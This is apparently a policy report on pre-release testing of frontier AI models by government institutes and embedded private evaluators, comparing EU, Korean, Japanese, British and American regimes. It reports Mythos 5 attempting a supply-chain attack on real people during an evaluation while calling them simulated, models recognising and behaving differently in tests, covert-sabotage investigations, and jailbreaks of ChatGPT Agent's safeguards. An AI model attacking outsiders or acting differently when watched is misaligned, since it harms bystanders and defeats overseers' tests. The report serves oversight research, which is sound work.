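Testing capable models is risky. OpenAI reports that on 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models. Attack code had reached a server on the public internet, although the set-up did not work and there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it. The institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. A day later Irregular, a private testing firm, told OpenAI of an incident in its own evaluations. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to ask any tester, public or private, about its containment measures before handing over a model.

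### Weaknesses that developers fixed

The best-documented effects on products date from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of them on 12 September that year.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to learn how the system was built, but attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, then found a way to combine them with a different kind of attack. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

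The early access probably helped by giving the testers time to understand the system. But users were exposed to the flaws between launch and repair. OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, which suggests it could have done so before launch if CAISI had found them by then.

UK AISI started earlier, in May 2025, when it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the internal rules on what to block. The testers could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's models for monitoring conversations. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that the testers could test each part separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked them out.

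UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by improving its enforcement or retraining its classifiers. The two sides met about once a week, and after each round of repairs UK AISI attacked the new version. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak (one method that works on many different requests) required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The collaboration began before both launches, so some of the repairs were probably in place when users first got the products.

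Anthropic describes a similar process, in which both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The institutes could compare models with no, partial and full protection, and they saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, which showed them how close an attack had come to being detected. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards because a simple patch would not have stopped related attacks. Anthropic doesn't separate the weaknesses found before deployment from those found afterwards, so its account doesn't show how many were fixed before a launch.

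Both accounts come from companies with a reason to present voluntary testing as a success. They are still fairly credible, because each company admits that government testers broke its own protections. It is harder to tell how much government testing added to other checks. OpenAI had also recruited 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who submitted 110 attempted attacks on ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat reports that 16 of those attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds and that the company's engineers deployed fixes before launch. Others might have found some of the flaws that the institutes reported. CAISI's combined attack is a stronger case for government testing, since the team needed skills in both conventional hacking and AI.

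In both accounts the tests led to changes in the safeguards, and neither company mentions moving a launch date. OpenAI argues that continuous collaboration can be worth more than a single evaluation before deployment. This is convincing for improving safeguards, because testers learn a system's weak points over months. But testers who have helped strengthen a product for that long may find it harder to advise against selling it. When the US government interrupted the supply of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export controls, not a testing agreement.

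### Promises, delays and refusals

Voluntary access started slowly in Britain. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers accepted that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release, but they did not commit to a date, a model version or a minimum period of access. Politico reported in April 2024 that several of the largest developers had still not given the British institute a model before release. By mid-2024 Anthropic had given it pre-release access to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

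In 2025 Google and its critics disagreed over whether it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with outside testers in time. Google opened the model to the public in March as an experimental version. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking safety commitments it made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model, though a check in April would have come too late to inform the decision to open it to the public.

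The word "experimental" is part of the difficulty. A company can treat a preview as another stage of testing and the later, official version as the release, even though the preview is enough for someone who wants to misuse the model. If an agreement promises access "before release" without defining "release", the developer can choose which date counts.

A plainer refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House's wider request to withhold new models from the institute came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to test the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and called this its policy for every new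 frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the effect and said the two governments were working closely together.

The request may explain why UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, as Mint suggests, but the dates make this uncertain. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, and the press learned of the request more than three weeks later. Bloomberg had earlier reported that UK AISI lacked access, but gave no explanation. UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. If the policy already applied to every new model, American testers must have finished with Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before release. Otherwise, the administration tightened its practice after Astra.

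UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models representing the main advances across the industry. That is a reasonable defence if competing models have similar abilities, because testing Astra then gives some idea of what Mythos 5.1 can do. But testing one company's model would not reveal faults specific to another model or weaknesses in another company's safeguards.

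If the American policy lasts, UK AISI will receive models later, even from developers that want to cooperate. A month of American testing followed by a month of British testing would mean a two-month wait, which few companies would accept given current competition. They would more likely give UK AISI a few days before launch, or access only afterwards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the developers offered another form of voluntary access, mainly to private organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to what its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised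 that OpenAI would do the same.

Such teams could see whether training had rewarded deception, or how staff used a model internally months before its launch. But they are not regulators, unlike bank supervisors, who answer to a state that can punish the bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre shared with staff from some of those companies.

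Anthropic first named Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's business, but it still has a commercial interest in keeping Anthropic as a partner.

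METR's access, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, comes closer to the original pledge. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what the company removed.

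These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic plans three levels of access, with METR at the highest, and its other partners have less freedom. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, starts at that level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.

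OpenAI followed on 16 November, making agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR examines the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and assesses its monitoring. Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

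In one of these investigations, a team of six from Apollo has four months to check whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. It will examine whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of publication. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

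Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved, so those employees could not raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

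Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety employees, so he has a grievance, but he also knows better than most what investigators need. Mowshowitz is less critical. He approves of the choice of evaluators and considers their investigations valuable, but he points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge.

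The four organisations can still find serious faults under these terms, because they have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that few government testers have seen. OpenAI decides whether their findings affect a release. Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight in decisions.

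## What makes a pre-release test informative, and how the regimes compare

Apollo's warning about access, resources and influence applies to government testers too. A government can get a model before release and still learn too little to affect the launch. Its testers need enough time, access that suits the question they are testing, and a model close to the one users will get. They also need the freedom to choose their tests, the skills and secure equipment to run them, the freedom to publish the results, and someone who can act on what they find.

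### Time and the version tested

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but testers often get far less, according to Charnock and colleagues. In one to three weeks, they can do little more than run public benchmarks and familiar attacks, which find the obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can repeat runs often enough to tell a real ability from luck. Brundage and colleagues report that independent organisations have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch.

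The American executive order asks for at most 30 days, which contain 20 to 22 business days. A developer that gave the full 30 days would therefore just meet the Code's standard. That standard does not apply to the Commission's own evaluations.

Longer tests can delay a launch. They can also become less accurate because developers keep changing a model until release. Charnock and colleagues warn that the final version may differ too much from the one testers received four weeks earlier. UK AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the earlier version completed the institute's 32-stage network attack in three of ten attempts, and a later one, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, did so in six of ten.

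Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone does not establish an improvement. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A government that relied on the earlier test would have underestimated the capabilities of the version the partners received.

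Testers can reduce this problem by starting early and repeating the most important tests on the final version. The developer then has to keep supplying new versions and explaining what it has changed. Testers also need to know which instructions, tools and surrounding software the developer will add for users, because these can greatly affect performance even if the model stays the same.

### Depth of access

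When Casper and colleagues criticised black-box audits in 2024, as far as the public knew, outside testers of closed models could only query them and read summary documents, so they could not study a model separately from its filters. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were letting the British and American institutes study models this way, but access to a model's internal workings is still rare.

Even limited internal access can reveal dangerous answers that repeated questioning misses. If the fictional model Heron gives a working answer to a dangerous question once in a thousand attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but an attacker who asks 10,000 times will almost certainly get it. If the developer lets the tester see the probability Heron assigns to each possible next piece of text, the tester can estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for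 it to appear. This works best for answers short enough to write out in advance.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to how much the model has changed:

- For a minor update, questioning the model with little background information may be enough.
- For a large jump in capability, testers should have partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about its training and safeguards.
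- Full access suits a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the test result.

They believe these levels correspond to the Code's "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but the Code does not state this explicitly. The AI Office could use such a scale to explain its demands, since the implementing regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

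Testers also benefit from seeing the developer's own results. At a minimum, the developer can give a yes-or-no assurance, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A full report is much more useful because testers can check whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model's ability or a badly designed test.

### Independent tests and published results

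Testers need to choose their scoring rules as well as their questions. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This reduces the risk of underestimating a dangerous ability. But a tester who counted refusals as failures could report a much less capable model from the same answers.

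Readers can judge such choices only if testers explain them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to assess the test and, where feasible, repeat it. Testers can publish after the launch, but if they never do, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer ignored a warning.

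The AI Office is still working out what terms would suit evaluators who work inside AI companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, it asked experts how much access such evaluators need, for how long, and on what grounds a company may redact their reports or delay publication. The office will discuss the answers at a workshop in January 2027.

### Skilled staff and secure facilities

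Good access to a model does not make up for weak testing methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to draw conclusions that hold outside the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A government therefore needs staff to judge how far results apply as well as staff to run benchmarks.

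The AI Office wants to make it easier to identify such people. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that in July 2026 the Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Korea and Japan can also learn from the international network of institutes, which has refocused on the science of evaluation, according to its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). Shared methods help a small institute, but it still needs its own researchers and secure computers.

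A poorly contained test can harm outsiders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in July in which Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during a UK AISI evaluation, targeting real people who had nothing to do with the task. UK AISI is one of the most experienced government testers, so a newer institute should have working containment before it asks for a similar model.

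### Somebody who can act

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluation can be part of a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides on release. This works only if the results arrive early enough for fixes and the developer is willing to delay the launch if the fixes fail.

A developer can also know about a problem and release the model anyway. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that the monitoring was less reliable. The company released the model, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. That decision may have been reasonable, and a better test would not necessarily have changed it. A government could have changed it only if it had the power to delay the launch, or if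 OpenAI had agreed beforehand which results would lead to a delay.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can meet all these conditions and still mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 746 records of AI activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use.

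The measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what they notice unprompted. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested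 too often for the results to be reliable.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

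The AI Office can order a developer to provide Heron, but it cannot stop Heron from detecting clues that it is being tested. Access to a model's internals may help testers reduce the effect of these clues. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal numerical values so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Testers could try this on a frontier model if the developer gave them the necessary access, by agreement or under an order, but they could not be sure that it had worked.

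### The regimes side by side

The table compares what each regime provides or has achieved. "Unknown" means that no public information settles the point.

| Condition | EU law as written | EU practice | Korea | Japan | British and American agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Doubtful for a new model, more likely for a new version of one on sale | None known | None; all 42 evaluations came after release | None known | Yes for several models, but UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 |
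| Time | Commission decides; no minimum | Unknown | Unknown | No test known | From under a week to several months |
| Depth | Can include weights and source code | Unknown | Unknown | No test known | Often includes versions without safeguards; access to weights unknown |
| Matching version | Commission names the model; right to an unfiltered version uncertain | Mythos 5 but not 5.1; configuration unknown | Tests released models | No test known | Varies; UK AISI tested a later Mythos Preview |
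| Choice of tests | Commission chooses | Unknown | Probably the institute's own | No test known | Institutes run their own tests |
| Publication | No duty to publish findings | No known results for Mythos 5 or Astra | At least one report | None known | Some results, often after release |
| Staff and facilities | Commission may hire experts | More staff; secure facilities under construction | Unknown | 31 staff; test facility planned | More than 200 staff at UK AISI; about 30 at CAISI in 2024 |
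| Power to act | Commission can restrict or recall a model on the market | ENISA has none; no known order from the Commission | Ministry can suspend an unsafe service | Guidance and publicity | Developer decides under the agreements |

Korea does well on matching the tested version to the one in use only because it tests models that people already use. Many of the unknowns about EU practice concern the terms of ENISA's access. The Commission could publish the length of access, the version tested and the state of the model's safeguards without revealing much that a competitor could use.

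### The case for compulsion

Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer that expects a bad result can decline the test and may lose only some goodwill. A legal duty makes refusal more expensive. The EU's fines are large enough to matter to many developers, whereas Korea's are tiny and Japan has none. But a penalty has little effect if the regulator never demands access. The AI Office is not known to have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 after Anthropic withheld it from ENISA.

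*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urges the EU to use those powers fully. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU should be able to check. This is a strong reason to test models as well as ask developers about them.

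A legal right would also make testers less dependent on a company's goodwill. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that UK AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, so a good working relationship had not guaranteed access to the next version.

The legal power to compel testing gives much less protection against another government, as the American order on Mythos 5 showed. A binding foreign demand might have given Anthropic a stronger reason to seek an exemption from that order, but Britain's own request for one failed.

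Testers with a right of access can also report bad news without fearing that the developer will exclude them next time. UK AISI publicly described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 at about the time it did not get to test Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and it withheld the new model from ENISA too. But a tester that depends on invitations has reason to worry about losing them, and may write more cautiously. A right of access would not remove this pressure from private experts whom the Commission hires, since they may want later work from the same developers.

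### The case against compulsion

Formal powers may arrive too late, as the EU's probably do for an entirely new model, but the EU's current power could be useful when a developer releases a model in stages. Mythos 5 had been with approved partners for 93 days when the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, long enough for three evaluations of 20 business days each. The AI Office could have ordered an evaluation before any wider launch if the Act already covered the model.

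A developer might also go to court or do no more than the order requires. Nobody can yet say how common this would be, because no access decision is publicly known. A regulator might lose the kind of help OpenAI gave UK AISI over months of repeated attacks and repairs. The AI Office can order a company to open a server, but it would struggle to order that kind of help. Compelled access is therefore a poor replacement for a developer's cooperation, though it is still better than no access.

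The cases give only limited support to another worry, that developers will share less at an early stage if a regulator can use what it sees against them. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the EU access even though the AI Office was about to gain its powers, and OpenAI provided Astra after those powers took effect.

Korea AISI and Japan AISI cannot punish anyone, yet neither is known to have received a model before release, so lacking the power to punish is evidently not enough to attract early sharing. Still, developers may be more guarded with the AI Office than with ENISA, which cannot fine them either. Legislators could reduce the fear of fines by promising not to base them on faults that a developer reveals in a voluntary early test and then fixes.

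To make compulsory testing work, a government has to pay for testers as well as pass a law. The objection that legal powers are useless without expertise is strongest in Japan, given the state of its institute. Britain's expertise helped it get models without any legal power, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. The EU can hire outside experts, but the AI Office needs to know enough to choose them and write a sensible demand.

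### Heron's 60 days

Suppose a company in California finishes training a model called Heron on day 0 and releases it worldwide on day 60. The company trained Heron from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps the model's weights private and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It already sells older models in the EU, Korea and Japan. Assume Korea's grace period has ended.

| Government | Can request access | Can demand information about Heron | Can demand access | Can use the public version |
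|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Before day 0 | Day 60, or earlier if duties cover the whole life cycle | Day 60, or earlier on the same reading | Day 60 |
| Korea | Before day 0 | Probably day 60, if the ministry suspects a breach | No clear right on any day | Day 60 |
| Japan | Before day 0 | No enforceable right on any day | No enforceable right on any day | Day 60 |

All three governments can ask for Heron at any time and obtain it as soon as the company agrees. But the Commission will probably learn of it first, perhaps months before day 0, because the EU requires early notification. The Korean and Japanese institutes may first hear of Heron when the company announces it.

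Twenty business days take 28 calendar days, so an evaluation of that length must begin by day 32 to finish before release, or by day 18 to leave two weeks for repairs. The Code normally requires the company to arrange an outside evaluation before launch, but the company can choose a private firm. If the company uses the Code's extra time for the full model report, the AI Office may not receive the report until day 81.

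If the AI Office had already consulted the AI Board, it could adopt a decision on day 60 demanding access. If it gave the company two weeks to comply, testers could start on day 74 and finish 20 business days later, on day 102, by which time users would have had Heron for six weeks.

In Korea, the institute could start testing the public version on day 60. The ministry could ask for records if it suspected the company had neglected its safety duties, but the institute would still need the company's consent to test Heron without its filter. In Japan, a ministry could cite the duty to cooperate even before day 0, though it could not punish a refusal.

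US policy could leave the EU, Korea and Japan with less time to test. Suppose US agencies review Heron for the full 30 days and the company shares it with no foreign government until they finish. A foreign evaluation of 20 business days would then fit before release only if the US review began by day 2. If the US review began on day 30, there would be no time left for a foreign evaluation before release.

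The EU's position would improve if the company supplied Heron to a commercial partner, a bank in Frankfurt, on day 25. The AI Office could then demand access from that day, but testers would need the model within a week to finish by day 60. If the company had instead built Heron by further training a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission's guidelines would support a demand even before day 0.
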